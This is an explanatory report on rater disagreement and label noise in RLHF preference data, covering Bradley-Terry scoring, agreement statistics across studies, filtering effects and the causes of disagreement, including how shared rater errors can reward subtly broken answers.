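# Rater disagreement and label noise in preference data, and the subtle AI failures they hide

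## How human comparisons become a training signal

Preference data are records of human judgments about language models' answers. In a preference comparison, a person reads a prompt and two answers and says which answer is better. AI developers collect tens of thousands of these comparisons, fit a scoring model to them, and then adjust a language model until its answers score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It is most useful for requests such as writing a letter of condolence, where a program can't check the answer the way it can check a sum.

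A rater is anyone who judges the answers, whether a crowd worker, a trained contractor, a researcher or an expert in the subject. Some comparisons are easy. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from a course on RLHF, gives an example in which the prompt asks why the sky is blue. One answer explains how air molecules scatter short wavelengths, and the other trails off into "it's basically just physics". In other comparisons, the choice is close to random. Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* reproduces a screen on which ChatGPT offered two answers with nearly the same content. Either way, the rater only judges one answer relative to the other. If both are wrong, the rater picks the one that seems less wrong, and the label looks the same as any other.

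### The pipeline

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, is a well-documented early case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was trained. About 40 contractors first helped write example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. For each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked four to nine machine-written answers. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so ranking is an efficient way to collect them. The researchers used the comparisons to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.

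In the last step, the language model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the language model towards answers with higher scores. A penalty kept the language model from drifting too far from where it started. This step used no human labels, so anything the raters noticed could affect it only through the reward model's scores.

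Which response counts as better depends on the instructions raters receive. When helpfulness and safety conflicted, Ouyang and colleagues had raters prioritize helpfulness for the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness for the final evaluation. The same rater could choose differently between the same two responses under the two sets of instructions.

More recent collections are more elaborate. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public set of more than 40,000 comparisons from the chipmaker NVIDIA, with over 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Three to five people independently judged each pair on a six-step scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and explained their rating in a sentence or two. They could search the web but could not use language models. Raters needed a relevant degree for science questions and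 work experience in software engineering for code.

Much of the detail in raters' judgments can disappear before training. Lambert notes that Anthropic's early work collected judgments on an eight-point scale, then kept only which answer the rater preferred. Meta used the strength of preference when training Llama 2, requiring a wider score gap when raters strongly preferred one answer, but dropped this for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

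Frontier developers still use human comparisons. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks the company pays workers to do. Developers also use AI models as judges, and according to Lambert, the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not public, so it is hard to say how much the human choices count.

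### From choices to scores

A rater's choice is left or right, while a reward model has to produce a number. Most developers connect the two with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which also serves to rank sports teams from the results of their matches:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that 73 raters in 100 will pick A. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction, because the formula uses only the difference. The predicted share for A is 50% when the gap is zero, 88% when it is 2, and 95% when it is 3.

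Training runs this calculation in reverse, starting from the raters' choices and finding scores that fit them. For each comparison, the loss (the quantity that training minimises) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's actual choice. With a gap of 1 in favour of A, a vote for A adds 0.31 to the loss and a vote for B adds 1.31. Votes for A widen the gap and votes for B narrow it, until the predicted share of votes matches the real one. If 73 of 100 raters pick A, the gap settles at about 1, and if only 55 do, it settles at 0.2.

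Variation between raters is informative because it determines the size of the gap between two answers' scores. If every rater picked the same answer, the best-fitting gap would be infinite. The gap measures how consistently people choose one answer, which can be quite different from how much the choice matters. A spelling mistake in the first line that everybody sees can produce a larger gap than a wrong drug dose that one reader in ten catches.

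*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions under which human judgments would follow this curve. The first is that every answer has a fixed true value, which each rater sees through a personal bias before picking whichever answer looks better. The second is that the differences between these biases are independent random draws from the bell-shaped logistic distribution. Independence fails if, for example, most raters overvalue tidy formatting. Their biases then no longer cancel, and the fitted score of a tidy answer includes a bonus for tidiness.

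Real raters break the assumptions in other ways too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists ambiguity, fatigue, task instructions, expertise and disagreement about values as further influences on the labels. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) assumes that each rater has their own values, plus some noise, and that training pools their choices into one scale, which loses information. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal which types of rater made them; that requires rankings of three or more answers. On a single pair, a 60–40 split between two groups with firm and opposite preferences looks the same as a 60–40 split among raters who are all undecided. Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation", which seems fair.

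Real preference data also has far fewer votes per answer than the example above, which used 100 raters for convenience. Sun and colleagues point out that each answer in a typical training set takes part in only one comparison. They contrast this with a public leaderboard that ranked 130 language models from more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. With so little data on any one answer, a reward model has to generalise from answers with similar features. A defect therefore lowers scores only if raters have marked down enough answers that share it and the network can recognise what those answers have in common.

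### Agreement and accuracy

The usual check on raters is to give two people the same comparisons and measure how often their choices match, which is called the agreement rate. The rate was about 73% among the raters who produced InstructGPT's training data.

That sounds better than it is, because two people who chose at random would match half the time. Kappa corrects for this. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give the general form: take the observed agreement, subtract the agreement that chance would produce, and divide by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance. For two options that raters choose equally often, chance agreement is 0.5, so

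kappa = (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46

on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The raters achieved slightly less than half of the agreement available beyond chance.

The agreement expected by chance depends on how evenly the labels are split between categories. Artstein and Poesio describe a task where 95% of items belong to one category. Two raters who guessed in those proportions would agree 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% would be worse than guessing. Preference comparisons are usually close to balanced, since there is no reason for the better answer to appear more often on the left or the right. In Wang and colleagues' data, the average preference was −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3.

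If 73% of raters prefer A on a given pair, two raters picked at random agree only 61% of the time, because both choose A with probability 0.73 × 0.73 and both choose B with probability 0.27 × 0.27. It is easy to confuse this agreement rate with the share of raters who prefer A.

Accuracy is the share of comparisons on which a rater picks the answer that really is better. Code often has a better answer in this sense, but the letter of condolence may not. High agreement does not guarantee high accuracy, since two observers, as Artstein and Poesio put it, "may well share the same prejudice while still being objectively wrong." *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the typical case of a rater who rewards a confident tone when the answer is false. If many raters do that, they will agree with one another even though they are all mistaken.

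Two groups of raters can have the same agreement rate but very different accuracy, so agreement alone doesn't show how often raters are right. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, and that raters make independent mistakes at the same rate on all of them. Then 73% agreement implies that each rater is right 84% of the time. Now suppose instead that one comparison in five contains a trap that misleads every rater. On those items the raters agree perfectly and are always wrong. For overall agreement to still be 73%, they must be right about 79% of the time on the rest, which makes their overall accuracy 63%.

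### A defect on 29 February

A prompt might ask for a short piece of code that takes the date a customer subscribed and returns the renewal date one year later. Answer B adds one to the year and keeps the day and month. It is brief, well commented and correct on almost every date. But if a customer subscribed on 29 February, that date doesn't exist the following year, and the program stops with an error. Answer A handles that case, but it is a few lines longer and its layout is clumsier.

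B contains a subtle failure, a real defect that a rater working under normal conditions often misses. Its detection rate, d, is the probability that one rater notices it. A rater who tries both programs on three or four ordinary dates will see identical results and judge on other grounds, such as comments and style. Both are legitimate criteria, which Wang and colleagues explicitly asked their code raters to assess.

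Raters can get this pair wrong in two ways. The first is random error. Suppose all of them spot the problem, but one in five clicks on the wrong answer through haste or a mix-up of left and right. These mistakes are independent across raters and equally likely whichever answer is better. Of 100 raters, about 80 still choose A. The mistakes shrink A's lead but do not reverse it, and adding raters makes the result more certain.

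Suppose now that nobody misclicks and the detection rate is 20%. Of 100 raters, 20 see the problem and choose A. If three quarters of the other 80 prefer B for its cleaner layout, the broken program wins 60 to 40. This is shared error, in which many raters make the same mistake on the same item. A thousand raters would split about 600 to 400, and the reward model would learn with more confidence that B is better.

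The result depends as much on the 80 raters who missed the defect as on the 20 who noticed it. If the layouts were equally good and the 80 split evenly, A would win by 60 to 40, and the defect would still visibly affect the data. If no one noticed the defect, the vote would reflect only the raters' preferences about layout.

Systematic labelling errors can mislead a model more than random ones. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta generated data with known true labels, corrupted the labels in different ways, and trained a small neural network on them. When the simulated human made random mistakes, they had little effect on what the network learned, and it predicted the true labels better than a test against the corrupted ones suggested. When the simulated human overused one label, the network learned to do the same, and its test results could overstate its real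 performance because the test labels had the same fault. Where the features were only weakly related to the labels, this could happen even with kappa above 0.8, which the field widely took as a guarantee of good data. The same mechanism applies to preference comparisons, since a reward model also learns patterns in human choices, but the thresholds do not carry over because the simulation used five categories and a single feature.

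Routine data cleaning does not separate the two kinds of error either. Of the three to five ratings on each pair, Wang and colleagues kept the three that agreed most closely, and discarded the pair if even those were far apart. They reasoned that a wide spread meant either the task was too subjective or raters had missed something important. Both explanations are plausible, and the spread looks the same in either case. Suppose five people rate the renewal programs. Four mildly prefer B, while the fifth has thought of leap years and marks A as much better. The rule keeps three of the mild preferences for B and deletes the only rating that reflects the defect.

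Any two of InstructGPT's raters disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons, for reasons ranging from taste to fatigue. If a rater misses a defect because they forgot about 29 February, their vote looks like any other in a split decision. Do the labels contain evidence of the defect that more labels or better statistics would reveal, or do they contain none, so that no calculation on them can recover it?

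## How often raters agree

When two people compare the same pair of AI-written answers and have to pick one, they usually agree 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% if they guessed. Agreement has not clearly risen since 2020, even though the answers have become far better. The rates are hard to compare across studies because research groups offer raters different numbers of options, treat ties differently, and often discard the ratings that disagree most before calculating agreement.

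### From 2019 to 2022

Some of the earliest figures for language models come from OpenAI. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed raters four short texts at a time. In one task the raters chose the most positive continuation of a passage from a book, and in another the best summary of a Reddit post. Two raters picked the same continuation 38% of the time and the same summary 46% of the time. The paper's authors labelled a sample themselves, and pairs of authors agreed 62% and 61% of the time. (The main text presents 38% and 46% as agreement between authors and raters, but the breakdown in the appendix puts that at 44% and 38%.)

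With four options, guessing gives 25% agreement, so these percentages look worse than they are. Kappa corrects for chance, which allows comparison with a choice between two options. Subtracting 0.25 and dividing by 0.75 gives kappas of 0.17 and 0.28 for the hired raters and about 0.49 for the authors. On a balanced two-option task, the same kappas would mean agreement of about 59%, 64% and 75%. The hired raters were clearly less consistent than the authors. They were freelancers working to a very fast turnaround, because the authors collected labels while the model was training.

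The following year, OpenAI selected and trained its raters more carefully. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained them on a shared set of summaries, told them which ones the researchers had chosen and why, and kept only people who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Each comparison now had two summaries, and the researchers left out cases where someone had no preference. Raters agreed with one another 72% of the time. On a subset that the researchers had also labelled, researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time and with raters 77% of the time. The gap between those last two figures could easily be chance, since their standard errors are four and two points. All three figures are weak evidence of how often untrained people would agree, because OpenAI had picked these raters partly for their agreement.

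Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT's training raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a second group from the same vendors, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. This is surprising because the test partly measured how closely people's rankings matched the researchers' own, which should have raised agreement among those who passed. If these figures cover whole rankings, both groups had an advantage over the summary raters, because a ranking of nine answers includes the best against the worst, which is an easier comparison than the fourth against the fifth.

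Two other developers ran similar checks in 2022. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers on only about 63% of comparisons. The company had selected these workers for their writing and conversation and had not filtered them by agreement. DeepMind asked people to choose among three answers from dialogue agents and found 67% agreement after dropping ties. Guessing among three options gives 33% agreement, so 67% is about as good as the InstructGPT figure.

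### Datasets since 2024

Newer public datasets often record how strongly a rater prefers an answer, and their creators report a weighted version of kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. On a scale from −3 to 3, two raters at opposite ends are six points apart, for a penalty of 36. If one thinks A is slightly better and the other thinks B is slightly better, they are two points apart, and the penalty is only 4. A reward model trained only on which answer won would get contradictory labels in both cases.

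In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual ratings for two datasets previously released with only combined ratings. Agreement between raters, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.268 in MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs and four raters for each, and 0.389 in HelpSteer2, which has three to five raters per pair. Raters favoured different answers, with at least one holding more than a slight preference, on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. On 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, each answer had at least one rater who considered it significantly better.

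*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reported much higher agreement. Raters scored each answer separately on a five-point scale, and the weighted kappa for helpfulness was initially 0.465. The researchers then clarified the guidelines, removed raters who kept disagreeing with the others, and used only the three closest of up to five ratings. Kappa rose to 0.706. Dropping prompts where the remaining scores differed by more than two points raised it to 0.791. Overall, the process removed about half of all annotations. Clearer guidelines can make raters judge more alike, but removing ratings that disagree raises kappa even if no one's judgment improves.

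Zhang and colleagues got a lower figure for the same dataset partly because they put the high-disagreement samples back in. They also derived preferences from the difference between a rater's scores for the two answers. Subtraction cancels whatever the answers have in common, while the random errors in the two scores add up, so the resulting preference is less reliable than the scores.

Kappa also falls when scores vary little. In HelpSteer2, kappa for coherence was only 0.428, even after all the filtering. The average coherence score was 3.64 out of 4, so raters probably disagreed mostly about small distinctions near the top of the scale.

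For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890, which they attribute to strict recruitment, quality control and filtering. The filtering alone guarantees a high value. Weighted kappa is one minus the ratio of the average squared gap between raters to the average squared gap expected by chance, which is twice the variance of the ratings. The preferences in this dataset have a standard deviation of 1.95, so the gap expected by chance is about 7.6. The three ratings kept for each pair can be at most two points apart, which limits their average squared gap to 2.67. Even with that much disagreement on every pair, kappa would be about 0.65.

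The same rule undermines a test of whether strong preferences are more reliable than weak ones. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) hid one rater's judgment at a time in HelpSteer3 and looked at cases where the other raters all favoured the same answer. The hidden rater agreed 96.35% of the time when the others' preference averaged between 1 and 1.5 points, and in all 3,929 cases when it was stronger.

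The filter produced that 100%. If the other raters average more than 1.5 points, at least one of them gave a 2 or a 3. A hidden rater who favoured the opposite answer would be at least three points away from that person, and Wang and colleagues had already removed any combination of ratings that far apart. Khorasani and colleagues caution that their result holds only where the other raters are unanimous. Strong preferences are quite likely more reproducible, but testing this requires the ratings that the release left out.

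### Other recent figures

Several smaller studies from 2025 and 2026 give figures with less filtering. In *TaP* (2025), which describes a method for generating preference data automatically, human raters agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples, compared with 60% to 75% in earlier work. *ReFigBench* (2026) tests how well AI systems rebuild scientific figures as editable PowerPoint slides. At least two people judged each of 154 pairs of these slides, and they agreed on 59.1%. That sample has a margin of error of about eight points either way, and ties were common, so the gap between the two studies is less certain than it looks.

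In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people judged 120 pairs of answers and could call a tie. The researchers excluded one person who agreed less with the rest. The other five reached 0.47 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for any number of raters. In 63% of their disagreements, one person had picked an answer and the other had called a tie. When both picked an answer, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether either answer was better. A rater who has to choose in such a case is choosing more or less at random, but the choice still enters the training data as a preference.

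Two studies, each with three raters and four labels, show how much agreement depends on the task. In *SocialArena* (2026), which evaluates the social intelligence of language models, all three raters gave the same label on 39.18% of items, and exactly two agreed on another 52.54%. The paper describes this as high consistency, since random labels would give full agreement only 6.25% of the time. But when exactly two of three raters agree, only one of the three possible pairs matches, so two raters picked at random agreed on about 57% of items (39.18% plus a third of 52.54%). In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), raters compared chains of reasoning using a fixed protocol with four criteria. All three gave the same label on 70 of 100 items, and the same calculation gives 78% agreement for two raters. Kappa between pairs of raters ranged from 0.67 to 0.77.

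Agreement is often low when people score one answer at a time. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support their users' agency, 468 crowd workers scored 900 answers. The alpha between one worker and the average of the others was 0.320. The paper suggests that some workers may have lacked the knowledge or time to judge the answers properly.

The table lists the main figures. Percentages can be compared only between rows with the same number of options, and weighted kappas only with other weighted kappas.

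| Year | Study or system | Task | Raters | Options | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | Most positive continuation | Two hired raters | 4 | 38% |
| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | Best summary | Two hired raters | 4 | 46% |
| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | Better summary | Two hired raters | 2 | 72% |
| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | Better summary | Two researchers | 2 | 73% |
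| 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | Answers to user prompts | Two training raters | 2, from rankings | 72.6% |
| 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | Answers to user prompts | Two held-out raters | 2, from rankings | 77.3% |
| 2022 | Anthropic assistant | Chat answers | Researcher and crowd worker | 2 | About 63% |
| 2022 | DeepMind dialogue agents | Chat answers | Crowd workers | 3 | 67% |
| 2024 | Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness of one answer | At least three per answer | 5-point scale | Weighted kappa 0.465, or 0.791 after filtering |
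| 2025 | Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref | Better answer, with strength | Four per pair | 5, including tie | Weighted kappa 0.268 |
| 2025 | Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Difference between two scores | Three to five per pair | Two 5-point scores | Weighted kappa 0.389 |
| 2025 | Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3 | Better answer, with strength | Three most similar of up to five | 6 | Weighted kappa 0.890 |
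| 2025 | *HumanAgencyBench* | Score for one answer | One crowd worker and the average of the others | Score | Alpha 0.320 |
| 2026 | *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* | Chains of reasoning | Three per item | 4 | Kappa 0.67 to 0.77 |
| 2026 | *ReFigBench* | Rebuilt scientific figures | Two or more per pair | 2 or tie | 59.1% |
| 2026 | Khorasani and colleagues, HelpSteer3 | Better answer, filtered data | Hidden rater and unanimous others | 6 | 96.35% to 100% |
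| 2026 | *SocialArena* | Social intelligence | Three per item | 4 | About 57% |
| 2026 | *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* | Better answer | Five per pair | 2 or tie | Alpha 0.47 |

### Similar answers

Agreement falls as the two answers become more alike. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, the researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time when they compared a summary from an early model with a human-written one. They agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same model after reinforcement learning. The same people did the same task in both cases, so most of the drop must come from the pairs themselves.

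The Bradley-Terry formula converts the share of raters who prefer the better answer into a gap between the two answers' scores. If all pairs of a given kind had the same gap, 80% agreement would mean that about 89% of raters prefer the better answer and the gap is 2.1. At 65% agreement, about 77% would prefer it and the gap would be 1.2. With a gap of 0.2, the better answer wins 55% of the votes and two raters agree 50.5% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from guessing.

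*ReFigBench* reports a similar result for an automated judge. The judge agreed with human raters about half the time when its scores for two figures were less than two points apart, and 87.0% of the time when they were more than ten points apart. This compares people with a program, so it doesn't directly measure how consistent people are with one another, but the pattern is the same across nearly 3,000 human judgments. *ReFigBench* now treats gaps below two points as ties.

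An agreement rate therefore depends on both the mix of pairs and the raters. A research group can raise it by choosing answers that differ more. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the two answers to each prompt always came from different models. During reinforcement learning, developers often need to compare two answers from the same model, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Those comparisons are more like the ones where Stiennon and colleagues found 65% agreement. A subtle failure makes for a similarly difficult comparison, because the two answers may look almost equally good to a rater who misses the defect.

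### The same rater twice

Some disagreement would remain even if everyone had the same tastes and knowledge, because people don't always make the same choice twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured this with pairs of answers to people's own ChatGPT queries, where only one answer in each pair drew on stored memories about the user. After three days, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% for pairs where they had originally found one answer much better, and 58.6% where they had found it only slightly better.

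Lack of expertise is an unlikely explanation, because the participants were judging which answer they would rather receive themselves. The answers in each pair weren't especially close either, since the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences. However, participants could answer "about the same", so some of the 32% who didn't repeat their choice may have moved to a tie rather than switched sides. The sample is also small, so the margin of error on the 68.0% is about 11 points, and the difference between strong and slight preferences (34 of 46 against 17 of 29) could be due to chance. The researchers still considered the slight preferences too unreliable for testing their reward model and used only the strong ones.

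Raters' consistency with themselves limits how often they can agree with each other. Suppose someone leans towards one answer in every pair and picks it 80% of the time. On two occasions they will make the same choice with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. They will also agree 68% of the time with another person who has the same leanings, but only 32% of the time with someone who leans the other way just as strongly. As long as choices on different occasions are independent, average agreement between people can't be higher than their average agreement with themselves. Better instructions could bring raters' leanings closer together, but agreement could not rise above that limit unless the instructions also made each rater more consistent.

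### From agreement to accuracy

If every comparison has a right answer, agreement can be converted into an estimate of accuracy. Suppose two raters are each right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Solving for a gives

a = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

For 73% agreement, the square root is √0.46, or about 0.68, which gives the 84% accuracy mentioned earlier. For 63% agreement, it is √0.26, or about 0.51, which gives an accuracy of about 76%. At the ends of the usual range, 60% agreement implies 72% accuracy and 80% agreement implies 89%.

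The number under the square root is kappa for a balanced choice between two options. Because of the square root, labels can be useful even when agreement is low. Two raters who are each right 60% of the time agree on only 52% of comparisons, for a kappa of 0.04. Someone who saw only the kappa might throw the data away, although each label is more likely to be right than wrong.

The formula also assumes that all comparisons are equally hard. Suppose instead that raters are always right on 46% of comparisons and guess on the other 54%. They still agree 73% of the time, but their accuracy is now 73% rather than 84%. If every comparison has a right answer, 84% is the highest average accuracy compatible with 73% agreement. The correction is tiny when comparisons differ only moderately in difficulty. If half the pairs had 65% agreement and half had 80%, the two extremes in Stiennon and colleagues'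 study, average accuracy would be about 83%.

Differences of taste make raters look less accurate than they are. Suppose raters always pick the answer they prefer. They all prefer the same answer on 46% of comparisons, and their tastes are evenly split on the other 54%. Agreement is again 73%, and the formula implies that each rater is wrong 16% of the time, although nobody has made an error.

When raters make the same mistakes, their agreement makes them look more accurate than they are. If one comparison in five misleads everybody, as in the earlier example, 73% agreement corresponds to 63% accuracy. The same problem applies to AI judges. In *TaP*, language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, well above the human raters. This may be because the models were more accurate or because they made the same mistakes.

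When most raters miss the same flaw in a pair, the formula overestimates their accuracy on that pair. In the example of the subscription program that fails on 29 February, 60 raters in 100 chose the broken version, so their accuracy was 40%. Two raters picked at random would agree 52% of the time, and from that the formula would estimate their accuracy at 60%. The equation has two solutions, one above 50% and one equally far below it, and the formula always returns the higher one.

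## What raters disagree about

Most disagreement in preference data is about things like length, formatting and what the prompt was asking for. Roughly a fifth of it involves errors in the answers. The most detailed breakdown comes from Zhang and colleagues, who sampled from the pairs on which raters' preferences diverged (39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2), read them and sorted them by cause.

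Researchers sorted the causes of rater disagreement into ten categories, based on 100 diverging pairs from each of two datasets. Three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to see whether they would assign the same causes. They agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.59 for one dataset and 0.58 for the other.

| Category | What raters split over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
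| Underspecified prompt | Two valid interpretations of the request | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists, headings or plain paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much the reader already knows | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to decline on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to say the task is impossible | 4% | 4% |
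| Complying or refusing | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Two refusals | Which way of refusing is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes, invented facts or broken output | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to 161% and 162% because a disagreement over one pair can have several causes. For example, one answer may be longer than the other, have more headings and also contain a mistake. Because of this overlap, adding the style rows together doesn't give the share of disagreements that involve style. Zhang and colleagues estimate that factors such as complexity, verbosity or an underspecified prompt influence over 75% of disagreements.

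In many of these disagreements, neither side is wrong. In response to a prompt to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, one model answer described the server as robust and scalable, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. For a prompt about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, the two answers were 356 and 53 words long.

Raters split at least partly over an error on about 5.5% of all pairs in MultiPref (14% of the 39% where raters diverged) and 5.8% in HelpSteer2 (24% of the 24% where they diverged). The samples are small, so the close match may be luck.

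These figures include only errors that the researchers recognised. Zhang and colleagues note that errors can be hard to detect and that raters may differ on how much they matter. Researchers can miss errors too. Someone categorising the disagreement over the two subscription programs would see that one was brief and tidy and the other longer and clumsier. Unless they thought of 29 February, they would file the disagreement under verbosity or format.

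### Mistakes in Anthropic's labels

Anthropic's public HH dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons records one choice per pair, so researchers can't see where its raters disagreed. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) instead compares those choices with the scores of eight leading reward models. All eight models matched the human label on 37% of pairs, between one and three matched it on 19%, and none matched it on 7%.

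Yeh and colleagues then took 40 pairs from each of four levels of agreement and had three new people judge them. These raters could say that both responses were good or both were bad, and they explained their reasoning. The researchers identified six sources of unreliability: plain mislabelling, highly subjective questions, different criteria, different thresholds for the same criterion, harmful advice in both responses, and false or irrelevant content in both.

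Mislabelling explained 64% of the cases where all eight models and most of the new raters disagreed with the original label. In one pair, a user asked what to buy their dog for Christmas. The original rater preferred an answer that suggested asking the dog over one that recommended a bed and toys, while every model scored the second answer higher.

Among the new raters, 94% of disagreements came from subjective questions, different criteria or different thresholds, and only 2% came from mislabelling. Having to explain their choices probably made these raters less careless, and the extra options meant that, unlike the original raters, they didn't have to pick a winner when neither answer was good. When the new raters called both answers bad, the reason was harmful advice in 39% of cases and false or irrelevant content in 36%.

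Comparing labels with reward models can reveal a careless choice, but is much less useful for finding subtle failures. If the original rater prefers a false answer and all eight models score it higher than the alternative, it ends up in the group with full agreement, which Yeh and colleagues treat as the most reliable.

### The item, the rater or the task

If some pairs were inherently ambiguous, people would disagree about the same ones however the question was asked. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, using 720 pairs from HH. Thirty-three graduate students took part. Two students judged each pair, and each student judged the same pairs in two formats at different times. In one format, they scored each answer from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both answers, chose one or neither, and said how large the difference was.

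Overall agreement was similar in the two formats. Two students made the same choice on 59% of pairs when they compared answers directly, and on 54% when the researchers derived the choice from the separate scores. But the items they disagreed about were mostly different in each format. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two students were at least three points apart. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the ambiguous items in the two formats was 0.25, compared with a little over 0.1 for unrelated sets of that size, so a few items were hard in both formats.

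A student's own choices in the two formats matched only 60% of the time, so changing the format altered the result about as much as changing the person did. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the formats may measure different things. But no student repeated the task in the same format, so ordinary inconsistency could explain much of the mismatch. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did repeat a task, and they preferred the same answer 68% of the time. With only two judgments per item, chance also strongly affects which items look ambiguous.

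Small language models disagreed about yet another set of items. When pairs of models with up to 8 billion parameters labelled the data, the overlap between the items they disagreed about and those the students disagreed about was less than 0.07. Disagreement between such models would therefore be a poor way to identify the pairs that people find difficult.

### Disagreement as noise

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, traces disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators. It also separates systematic variation from random variation. Researchers differ on how much of the disagreement in preference data is systematic and how much is random.

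Standard training treats disagreement as noise around a shared judgment. There is a good case for this, since independent mistakes cancel out across many labels, and Yeh and colleagues found many labels that were wrong. They flipped or removed the labels they considered unreliable and trained a model on the result. With GPT-4o as the judge, that model won or tied against one trained on the original data on 77% of 100 prompts. Averaging can make sense even for real differences of taste, since a developer who releases one model has to choose a typical length for its answers.

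*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence that labels can be arbitrary. The researchers had GPT-4o judge which of two answers better followed each of 21 principles for chatbots, such as avoiding harm. When at least one principle favoured one answer and none favoured the other, human raters still chose the answer that no principle favoured 28.9% of the time in the harmlessness part of HH, and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. Some of these choices were surely mistakes, but the percentages are not error rates, because the raters had not worked from these 21 principles and GPT-4o may have misjudged some pairs.

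### Disagreement as diversity

The case for preserving disagreement is that a majority label can be wrong for a large minority. If 60% of people want a short answer and 40% want a long one, neither group has made an error. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement in their results to individual preferences. They object that reward models trained in the usual way favour one answer about as strongly when raters disagree as when they agree.

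In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) tested whether disagreement depends on who the raters are. They had 100 people each rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100, so differences between people could not come from seeing different material. They also collected each person's background, values and moral views. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings on average, while more educated, male or liberal raters gave lower ones. Some effects depended on the subject. For example, political affiliation changed how much weight raters gave to harm to children.

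These patterns were statistically reliable but small. Traits alone explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when interactions between traits were included, while features of the prompts explained 27.3%. Li and colleagues note that most of the variation in their design lies between prompts, which limits how much traits could explain. They also found that AI safety models predicted ratings better when adapted to the individual rater. This is stronger evidence of lasting differences between people, though some of the gain could come from habits such as giving high scores to everything.

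### No stable preference

Both readings assume that a rater has a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters often don't have one. They draw on research into opinion surveys, where people answer questions they have no view on and may give very different answers months later. They call such answers non-attitudes. In other cases, people construct a preference on the spot from whatever catches their attention. Averaging non-attitudes cannot recover a shared judgment, and preserving them as diversity would treat arbitrary answers as values.

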